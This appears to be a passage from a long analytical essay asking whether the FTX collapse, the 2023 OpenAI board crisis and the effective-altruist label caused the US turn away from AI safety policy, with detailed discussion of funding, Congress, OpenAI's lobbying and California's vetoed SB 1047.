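At first the collapse slowed the movement's other large funder too. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, none of the funds it directed were exposed to FTX, but it expected applications from stranded grantees and had less to spend after a fall in Meta's share price. It therefore paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and movement growth for what it hoped would be about a month, and said it would apply a higher standard afterwards. It then invited applications from people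 who had lost Future Fund money. It records $753,162 in support for individuals among them who needed to change careers, and lists grants to organisations separately.

FTX's funding was slow to be replaced, and for a time the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, had a shortfall of about $450,000 a month. By 2024 it was giving roughly $4 million a year to AI safety, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was giving about $13 million.

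The timing doesn't fit the claim that lost grants caused the policy turn. Funding was tightest in late 2022 and 2023, when governments were taking up AI safety, and it was growing again by the time they turned away. The lost grants could still have had a delayed effect, since policy research takes years to influence anything and the two people at the Federation of American Scientists would have been at work until 2025. But two people seem unlikely to have prevented the turn.

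Political money might have made more difference. In May 2022 Bankman-Fried said he expected to spend over $100 million on the 2024 election, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, especially if Trump ran. By October he had called the larger figure a "dumb quote". If FTX had been sound, the Democrats might have had one of their largest donors ever, who also cared about AI risk. But Kamala Harris's campaign outspent Trump's and she lost, so another $100 million would probably not have changed the result. Bankman-Fried was also trying to please both parties because he wanted favourable crypto rules, so he might not have spent heavily against a candidate who was promising them.

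### Did the crypto crackdown help Trump?

Most of the events in this explanation are on the public record. In June 2023, seven months after FTX failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest remaining crypto exchanges. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to end the Democrats' "crypto crackdown" and, in the next item, to repeal Biden's AI order. Later that month Trump, who had once said bitcoin seemed like a scam, told a bitcoin conference he would fire SEC chairman Gary Gensler. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had invested heavily in both crypto and AI, endorsed Trump that month, citing his policies on both.

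The causal links between these events are much less certain. The SEC's dispute with the crypto industry predated FTX's collapse. The agency had sued the crypto company Ripple in December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and Gensler had been saying since 2021 that many crypto tokens were securities and therefore subject to SEC rules. The case against Coinbase concerned unregistered trading and did not allege that the company had stolen deposits, as FTX had. The collapse probably made regulators bolder and left the industry with fewer friends in Congress, but the SEC might well have sued Coinbase without it.

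It is also unclear how much of the industry's money moved toward Trump because of the lawsuits. Fairshake, the largest crypto political action committee, drew most of its funds from Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen's firm. It backed congressional candidates of both parties and stayed out of the presidential race. Some investors who backed Trump disliked Biden's AI order, which gave them a reason to support him even without the lawsuits.

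The whole explanation holds only if FTX made the crackdown harsher, the harsher crackdown moved donors to Trump, their support affected his platform or his victory, and the AI policy followed from that. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of about 24 per cent, so the explanation can be doubtful even if each step is plausible. The most useful evidence would be testimony from donors or campaign staff that the AI promise was part of an agreement over crypto. The platform put the two promises side by side, which is suggestive, but a party that wants to sound friendly to new technology would naturally do that anyway.

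Still, FTX could most easily have had a large effect by this route, because it runs through a presidential election. If this happened, the FTX collapse would have contributed to the policy turn, but not by damaging effective altruism's reputation, so it would not support the claim that "effective altruism's scandals" caused the turn.

### What happened in the following year

In 2023, the year after FTX collapsed, the federal government issued Executive Order 14110 on AI and announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute. If the collapse had discredited AI safety in Washington, federal AI policy should have become less friendly to it that year. Biden signed the order while Bankman-Fried was testifying at his trial in New York. That was a bad week for effective altruism's reputation, but officials had by then been working on the order for months.

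Opinion moved the same way outside Washington. Researchers surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose among both Republicans and Democrats. The survey is valuable because it covers officeholders and began before FTX failed, but it did not include state or federal officials. If local officials know as little about effective altruism as other adults do, only five to ten of the 504 would have had any real knowledge of it, so the survey could not have detected damage to the movement's reputation.

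The survey results are harder to interpret because one round took place before both the FTX bankruptcy and the release of ChatGPT, and the other took place after both. Suppose that FTX made officials a little more suspicious of AI safety advocates while ChatGPT made them much more worried about AI. Support for regulation would still have risen, and the total would not have shown the harm done by FTX. Separating the two effects would require officials who had heard of the fraud but not of ChatGPT, and there were almost certainly few of them by the summer of 2023.

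The rise in support is therefore strong evidence against a large effect from the FTX collapse and weak evidence against a small one. Together with the date of EO 14110, it counts heavily against the claim that the collapse was necessary for the AI policy turn. The collapse could still have contributed, but only modestly or later.

### Could the damage have been delayed?

People who think FTX mattered can reply that its collapse harmed effective altruism only once a second scandal followed. A sympathetic official could conclude after the first that the movement had been unlucky in a donor, but might see a pattern after the second. On this account, FTX made the OpenAI board crisis look like the latest failure of a movement with bad judgement, when it would otherwise have looked like an obscure quarrel within a company. Journalists connected the two events almost immediately, and Bankman-Fried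 had been convicted only fifteen days before Altman's dismissal, so the fraud was fresh in readers' minds.

The account is plausible, and opponents of AI regulation did eventually cite FTX. In February 2025, the day after Vice-President Vance's speech at the Paris summit, a commentator who welcomed the speech argued that Bankman-Fried had pioneered a strategy of asking Congress for rules that would burden his competitors. He claimed that AI companies had copied this strategy, and that Moskovitz had taken over the funding of the same organisations when FTX failed. The claim about Moskovitz has some basis, since Open Philanthropy had openly invited Future Fund grantees to apply. But in the passages the commentator quoted, Vance blamed established companies for seeking regulation and did not mention FTX or effective altruism. Trump had also already signed EO 14179 by then, so the article shows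 how the fraud could help to justify a change of policy after the fact, as the label reading predicts.

A delayed effect is also difficult to test, because almost any later setback can be blamed on it. If there was one, it should have left some evidence between November 2022 and November 2023, such as officials cancelling meetings, declining to cite EA-funded research or asking fellows who paid their salaries. The rumour about frightened policy staff would be evidence of this kind, but nobody has confirmed it. The delayed effect also depends on the board crisis having revived officials' suspicions about FTX, so if the crisis did not change their minds, there was no delayed effect.

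## Did the OpenAI board crisis change AI policy?

The board crisis is in one respect a stronger candidate than FTX for a cause of the AI policy turn. It happened at the best-known AI company, in view of the people then writing AI rules, and began eighteen days after Biden signed EO 14110. But it is less clearly an effective-altruist scandal, because that depends on why the directors dismissed Altman, and they explained their decision badly.

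### Five days in November

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and a majority of its members could remove the chief executive without warning. In November 2023 it had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Semafor counted the three outsiders as the directors with "deep ties" to effective altruism. They needed Sutskever's vote for a majority, and Semafor described his views on AI only as generally sympathetic to the movement's. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and if they had stayed, four votes would not have been a majority of the nine-member board.

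On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company within hours.

On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the board had fired him because of a breakdown in communication, and that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices.

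On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Fortune (2023) reported that Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman. The directors instead chose Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. They stood by the dismissal in a memo to staff that night, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out*.

Early on Monday, Shear (2023) wrote on X that he had checked the reason before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and apologised for his part in firing Altman.

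Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, and he was back in the job on Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

### Why the directors did it

The word "specific" in Shear's denial leaves room for a general worry about safety. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* covered his post alongside a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. Sutskever had reportedly told staff that Altman's behaviour undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. These accounts are compatible, because the directors may have had no dispute with Altman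 over any particular model and still thought that they could not supervise a dangerous technology if the chief executive misled them.

Better evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put several participants under oath. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. According to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he had compiled evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" at the board's request, in a document that he had earlier said ran to 52 pages. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati similarly described Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite. She had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, so she was no ally of the board, though by 2026 she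 was running a competing company.

Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who left in 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without proper communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony deserves less weight. But McCauley made the same complaint, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

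People with and without known ties to effective altruism therefore had the same grievance, which makes the dismissal look more like a dispute about honesty than an ideological coup. However, Sutskever confirmed that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which its leaders would take over OpenAI. This suggests an ideological motive, because Anthropic had closer ties to the movement than any other large AI company, and directors who only wanted an honest chief executive had many other candidates. They reportedly did approach some of those candidates, including a former head of GitHub. The movement's ideas probably made Toner and McCauley more willing to act on their distrust, but there is little sign that those ideas caused it.

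### How it became an effective-altruist affair

Officials in 2023 had only the news coverage, not this testimony. The board had explained Altman's firing in a single vague sentence, so reporters looked for reasons in the directors' biographies and found that several had ties to effective altruism. Shear's appointment strengthened the impression that the movement was behind the firing, because he had said earlier that year that advanced AI might destroy humanity.

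The link to FTX rested on an analogy and a few shared connections. Semafor's reporter argued that effective altruists had isolated themselves from practical expertise. The board had apparently dismissed Altman without advice from lawyers or communications staff, and Bankman-Fried had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and ignored ordinary rules for judging risky investments. McCauley also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that had received millions of dollars from FTX and its affiliates. Nobody suggested that OpenAI's directors had stolen anything, but both stories involved poor judgement by people who claimed to reason unusually well, and a politician could remember that without following the details.

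Investors adopted the same explanation. The week before the dismissal, Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, had answered questions about the company's unusual structure with "who freaking cares?" Days after it, he wrote an opinion article blaming the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Ten months later, when this explanation had had time to spread, OpenAI was planning to free itself from the non-profit's control. Aaronson, a computer scientist who supported AI regulation, wrote in the blog post *Sad times for AI safety* that many people now thought the old board's fears had been vindicated. He regretted that the directors had never explained those fears clearly.

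### The backlash that was already under way

In mid-October 2023, five weeks before the crisis, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* documented how much AI policy work Open Philanthropy was funding. Open Philanthropy had in effect created the Horizon programme, which was paying more than a dozen fellows in agencies, committees and the offices of the senators most involved in AI legislation. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three leading AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow, although Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

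Open Philanthropy had also given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring to study AI and biological risks. It had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since the center was founded. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several people outside RAND. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

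The funders and fellows' organisations disputed the interpretation more than the facts. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. In an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. RAND said its rules kept funders from influencing its findings, and that Alstott had wanted his proposal kept private because it was unfinished. The Senate offices that replied said members or senior staff made the decisions.

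The law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and Horizon listed many of its placements on its website, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in calling the influence "covert" in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The conflict-of-interest complaint was more serious. A congressional watchdog told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had a policy interest, and Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Congress was considering regulating.

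Most of the critics Politico quoted wanted *more* regulation of AI. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Opponents of AI regulation could later use her argument about entrenchment without supporting the other rules she wanted.

Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported on 20 October, before the board crisis, that Daniel Colson had tried to distance himself from effective altruism after Bankman-Fried's arrest. Colson had once been an active leader in the movement and now ran a new group campaigning on superintelligence, which had met two dozen lawmakers since its launch in August. This is some evidence that FTX had made the label a burden, but also that a group whose leader had ties to the movement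 could still get meetings in Congress.

Some investors had gone much further than the academics. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay that compared believers in AI catastrophe to a cult and warned that companies would use their fears to win protection from competitors. In a manifesto of 16 October he named "existential risk" among the ideas behind what he saw as a campaign against technology. On 3 November, four days after EO 14110 and two weeks before the board crisis, his firm and its allies wrote to Biden to complain about the order's possible effect on open-source AI.

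The crisis therefore cannot have started the backlash against effective altruism in AI policy, whether from investors or from advocates of stronger rules, but it could have given that backlash a larger audience. The best test is what Congress did in the following weeks.

### What Congress did in December

On 14 December 2023, four weeks after Altman's dismissal, six leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to make through the new AISI. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signatories as the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and both parties' leaders on two subcommittees. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted details of the institute's funding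 methods and oversight.

Politico reported the letter as a rebuke over a planned partnership with RAND. Its story, reposted as *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, described RAND as a think tank tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and the "controversial" effective-altruism movement. The lawmakers complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process. They also criticised the research itself, and wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy". *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, published by COSSA, an association of social-science organisations, lists their other criticisms: findings that cited one another, little rigorous criticism, and disagreement over basic definitions.

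This letter gives the contributing-cause reading more support than any other official reaction in the weeks after the crisis. Members of both parties suddenly doubted a research field that the movement had largely funded. But they asked for better and more fairly chosen safety research, not less of it. Politico's investigation had given them a reason to look at RAND before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Reporters were also uncovering new facts in December, including RAND's role in shaping EO 14110, which DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) describes. A lawmaker who knew nothing about the board crisis could have signed the letter. The committee had itself hosted a Horizon fellow.

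### Did the movement's people lose their standing?

Other official responses to the crisis had little to do with effective altruism. Within three weeks, Britain's competition authority opened a preliminary inquiry into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and reporters learned that the US Federal Trade Commission was examining it too. Officials seem to have been concerned first with how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI.

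Five months after the crisis, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at AISI. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and had close ties to effective altruism. Raimondo appointed him despite reported objections from NIST staff over those ties, which had become a liability inside the agency. In September 2024, Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, invited Toner to testify before their Judiciary subcommittee as an expert on AI companies. She was the director most closely associated with Altman's dismissal, and she advised the senators on how to regulate firms like his.

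We can't learn much from either case about officials who were already hostile. Blumenthal and Hawley had favoured licensing before the crisis, and Raimondo served a president who had committed heavily to AI safety. The people who wrote Trump's AI policy were not yet in office. If the movement lost its standing with them because of the crisis, the evidence would have to come from the campaign or the transition.

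The crisis also gave some people a reason to favour regulation. Earlier that November, Microsoft's president had presented OpenAI's non-profit board as a reason to trust the company. That argument became much harder to make after the board failed to remove Sam Altman. McCauley said in court in 2026 that the failure of OpenAI's internal governance was a reason for stronger government rules.

### The directors who left

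When Toner and McCauley left, OpenAI lost two directors who might have restrained it. If their departure changed federal policy, it presumably did so by changing how the company behaved or what it told the government. But the old board had not restrained the company much. On McCauley's account, the board was not told of the decision to release ChatGPT. It is hard to believe that it was closely supervising the company's lobbying. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on safety, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated the model, which also happened before the crisis. And D'Angelo, one of the three directors on Semafor's list, stayed.

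The departures did remove the threat of dismissal, which may have mattered more than day-to-day supervision. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and the company disbanded Campbell's team the same year. Altman was freer to speak in Washington afterwards, but his message there changed only gradually.

### What OpenAI asked the government for

On 16 May 2023, six months before the crisis, Altman proposed to Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. On 8 May 2025, eighteen months after the crisis, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

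| Date | Request or event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman proposes a licensing agency, safety standards and audits |
| Nov 2023 | *OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates Altman* |
| May 2024 | Altman favours an international agency for the most powerful systems, but warns against overregulation |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI opposes California's SB 1047, preferring federal rules, and agrees to voluntary testing by AISI |
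| Nov 2024 | *Trump wins the election* |
| March 2025 | OpenAI asks the White House to shield companies from state AI laws, with voluntary federal cooperation |
| May 2025 | Altman calls mandatory approval before release "disastrous" |

If the crisis had changed OpenAI's position, the change should have appeared by early 2024. But six months after his return, Altman still wanted an international body to oversee the most powerful models. By August 2024, before the election, the company had become less willing to accept binding rules and opposed a particular state law. Its most complete reversal came in the spring of 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order. The election fits the timing of the change better than the board crisis does, but it does not explain all of it. Altman may also have been adjusting to his audience, since Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, was working on a licensing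 plan, while Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, opposed anything like one.

The 2023 testimony may also make OpenAI's shift look larger than it was. The company had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose AI out of the strictest category of the EU's planned law, so it was already resisting some rules before Altman asked Congress for others. Support for licensing was also not a sign of effective-altruist influence. Anthropic was closer to the movement than OpenAI but more sceptical of licensing at the time. Its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

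OpenAI changed its position too late to have begun the federal turn. Republicans promised to repeal EO 14110 in July 2024, a month before OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Altman's "disastrous" remark came more than three months after EO 14179. The company may have influenced what the administration did later, including the action plan and the campaign against state laws.

### Ten months of safety measures

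Governments kept adopting AI safety measures after the crisis. The table lists the main ones up to September 2024 and shows which were already in preparation.

| Date | Measure | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries endorse guidelines for secure AI development | Before the crisis |
| Dec 2023 – Aug 2024 | EU agrees, adopts and brings into force its AI Act | Proposed in 2021 |
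| Jan 2024 | US Commerce Department begins requiring reports from developers of powerful models | EO 14110 |
| April 2024 | US and UK agree to test AI models jointly | After the crisis, through institutes set up before it |
| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law on high-risk AI systems | April 2024 |
| May 2024 | Governments at Seoul back a network of safety institutes | Bletchley process |
| Aug 2024 | AISI signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | After the crisis, through an institute set up before it |
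| Aug 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | February 2024 |
| Sept 2024 | Commerce Department proposes a regular reporting rule | EO 14110 |
| Sept 2024 | US, UK and EU sign the Council of Europe's AI convention | Before the crisis |

The federal rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the claim that the crisis was a necessary cause of the policy turn. The Biden administration was still building on EO 14110 ten months after the crisis, so the crisis could have produced the federal turn only through the people who replaced that administration. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that most of the table records work already under way, which bureaucracies tend to finish. The EU, for example, was unlikely to abandon a law it had been negotiating since 2021 because of a boardroom dispute at an American company.

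The measures that lawmakers began after November 2023 are a better test, but the only two clear ones are in Colorado and California. Colorado's law deals mainly with discrimination, which was never the movement's priority. California's SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk, and the state's politicians could hardly have missed the crisis, yet Aaronson notes that the bill passed the legislature overwhelmingly. California's legislators, at least, did not think the OpenAI affair had discredited regulating catastrophic risk.

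The table omits one change that could support the contributing-cause reading, which is the decline of interest in federal licensing for advanced AI. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in September 2023, and the idea had serious support. The AI policy roadmap that Heinrich, Rounds, Young and the Senate majority leader published in May 2024 leaned heavily toward funding innovation and did not propose a licensing scheme. Interest in licensing faded during the six months after the crisis, perhaps partly because the crisis made the best-known advocates of strict oversight look incompetent. But industry lobbying was also growing in those months, and Congress had passed no major law on technology companies' conduct in years, so licensing would probably have failed anyway.

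Testing the label reading requires a fight over a particular rule, and SB 1047 provided one.

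## Was the SB 1047 veto a reaction to effective altruism?

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, less than three months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Opponents attacked both the bill's contents and the effective-altruist money behind it until Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The fight is therefore a good case for studying the effective-altruist label's effect on a particular decision. A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill from Wiener that had many of the same supporters.

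### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The first figure is the one Biden had used in EO 14110. Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
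- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and the bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's attorney general, who could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations.

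Wiener also proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whistleblower protections, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. But most of the bill dealt with misuse and loss of control, the two dangers Karnofsky cited in 2016 as reasons to fund AI work. If effective altruism's reputation was going to defeat any rule, this bill was a likely candidate.

### Who was behind it

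Three outside groups with very different connections to effective altruism sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

The Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group led by Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the Center in November 2022, according to its grant page, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. It added about $4 million in April 2023 and almost $1.9 million that October, for a total of just over $11 million. The October payment was an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operating costs. So Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, had decided to stop supporting the Center four months before Wiener introduced the bill, although its grants probably still covered some of the Center's expenses during the campaign.

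Encode Justice was a youth organisation. As of 2026, its *Donate* page lists Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, among its funders. The Future of Life Institute's $250,000 grant came in February 2025, after the veto, so neither the page nor the grant is good evidence of who funded Encode in 2024. Economic Security California Action was a progressive group interested in sharing AI's benefits widely. Astral Codex Ten, a rationalist blog that supported the bill, credits the group with the idea for CalCompute and jokes that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy".

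Many other supporters came from outside the movement, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump, also backed the bill, though in 2022 he had publicly called a book by MacAskill a close match for his philosophy. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another supporter, is a long-time effective altruist and is linked to the OpenAI affair through his wife, Tasha McCauley. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, the large AI company closest to the movement, asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended version.

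The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. After amendments, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate 30–9 the next day. Published tallies differ slightly: *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, gives the last vote as 29–9, and Astral Codex Ten has 49–15 in the Assembly. By May, senators had had eighteen months to react to FTX and six to react to the board crisis, and only one voted no. Senate opposition grew over the summer, when companies and investors were campaigning against the bill and there was no new effective-altruist scandal.

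### The reasons Newsom gave

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the popular arguments that there was no problem to solve and that a state had no business regulating national-security risks. He objected to how the bill chose what to regulate.

Newsom complained first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He described the bill's coverage accurately. A state agency could have revised the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so a cheap but dangerous model would not have been covered. Astral Codex Ten argued that the complaint was insincere because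 nobody in the fight had wanted small models covered. Opponents had feared the bill would cover them, and supporters had promised it would not.

Newsom also objected that the rules ignored how a system was used. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions", whether or not it was deployed in a risky setting or given sensitive data. Opponents had made this argument for months, and it fit with the more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that Newsom had signed in the previous 30 days. Supporters answered that regulating uses does little about terrorism, since a terrorist who adapts a powerful model will not obey California's rules on its use.

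Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and to keep pace with the technology. This is the closest he came to criticising the bill's backers, because opponents accused "doomers", their word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, of regulating from speculation. But his example of an evidence-based approach was the federal AISI, where the head of AI safety, Christiano, had close ties to effective altruism. AISI would have been an odd choice for a governor who wanted to distance himself from the movement, though Newsom may not have known about those ties.

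Newsom also mentioned innovation, and he opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That gave him an economic reason to be cautious, whoever had sponsored the bill. None of his stated reasons concerned the sponsors or their money.

### What opponents argued, and where

Much of the campaign against the bill was about its contents. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The claim was exaggerated, because the criminal penalties were for perjury. On 15 August, Wiener replaced them with civil penalties. Tech Policy Press reports that he also dropped a proposed new regulatory division that day, narrowed the attorney general's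 power to act before any harm occurred, and lowered the standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. California State Assembly staff had already answered this objection in a committee analysis, and the final text applied the shutdown requirement only to models and copies under the developer's control. The objection about liability was stronger. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that developers would be held responsible for crimes that strangers committed with their models. Under the final text, a company that released a model openly did remain partly responsible for copies that other people had cheaply modified.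 Companies could reasonably object to that without knowing who had paid for the campaign.

Ball also attacked the bill's backers, writing that effective altruists had gained influence over Wiener through years of working with him on housing, and that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name". Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded in July to a list of the bill's supporters by posting "EA just doing EA things". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* named Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn as the wealthy men behind the AI safety movement.

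| Who | When in 2024 | About the content | About the backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator's startup letter | Summer | Developers could go to jail | |
| Garry Tan | July | | "EA just doing EA things" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Less innovation and investment, weaker US lead | |
| Fei-Fei Li | August | Shutdown duty would harm open-source AI | |
| Dean Ball | August | Liability for other people's crimes | Effective altruists influenced Wiener and wrote the bill |
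| OpenAI | 21 August | Federal rules are better than a patchwork of state laws | |
| Reason | Summer | Regulates technology instead of its uses | Billionaires, including Bankman-Fried, paid for it |

People who attacked the bill's backers mostly did so in posts and magazines read by the technology industry, while companies' letters to Wiener focused on the bill's content. Andreessen's firm had a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead, but its letter began by calling Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "laudable". The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quoted OpenAI's letter, which asked for federal rules. The companies may have thought that talk of effective altruism would not persuade a Californian official, or they may have preferred to raise it privately.

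The timing fits the label reading well. The attacks on effective altruism came about twenty months after FTX failed, when there was a bill to defeat. They also relied little on the fraud. Bankman-Fried's name made the Reason article's list of donors look worse, but the complaint that rich men were buying doomsday legislation would have worked with only Moskovitz and Tallinn on the list.

Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund tried to answer the "doomer" charge by telling KQED that people did not need to believe in a Terminator scenario to support the bill, because AI could also help hackers and makers of biological weapons. From the New World, a newsletter by the writer of the Reason article, treated such arguments as evidence that effective altruists were disguising their real aims. A reader who accepts that will count any argument for AI safety as evidence of the movement's influence, which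 makes the charge very hard to disprove.

The newsletter also quoted Ball's explanation of why Washington had become less enthusiastic about regulating AI. He thought effective altruists had dominated early AI policy because few other experts had taken part. From autumn 2023, Senate leaders held "Insight Forums" attended by more than 150 people, including academics, investors and trade unionists, and the rhetoric calmed down. Ball strongly disliked the movement's influence, but his explanation does not depend on FTX or the OpenAI board crisis.

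### Would Newsom have admitted it?

An official who rejected a bill because of its backers would probably give other reasons. Newsom had nothing to gain from insulting the legislators who had just passed the bill by large margins, or the actors' union that supported it, since Hollywood matters in California. His veto message doesn't mention effective altruism, but we would expect that omission whether or not the movement influenced him, so the message is weak evidence. His private conversations and his later treatment of the bill's backers would be better evidence.

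Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, blamed the veto on the private influence of Newsom's wealthy allies. The investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. He had helped rally the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to remove Newsom from office, and had given $200,000 to help defeat it. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Tan were also influential opponents. On this account, the supporters lost because their opponents had been building political influence for decades, while the AI safety movement had barely existed that long. The blog suggested that Andreessen's firm, the loudest opponent, might not have had the most influence.

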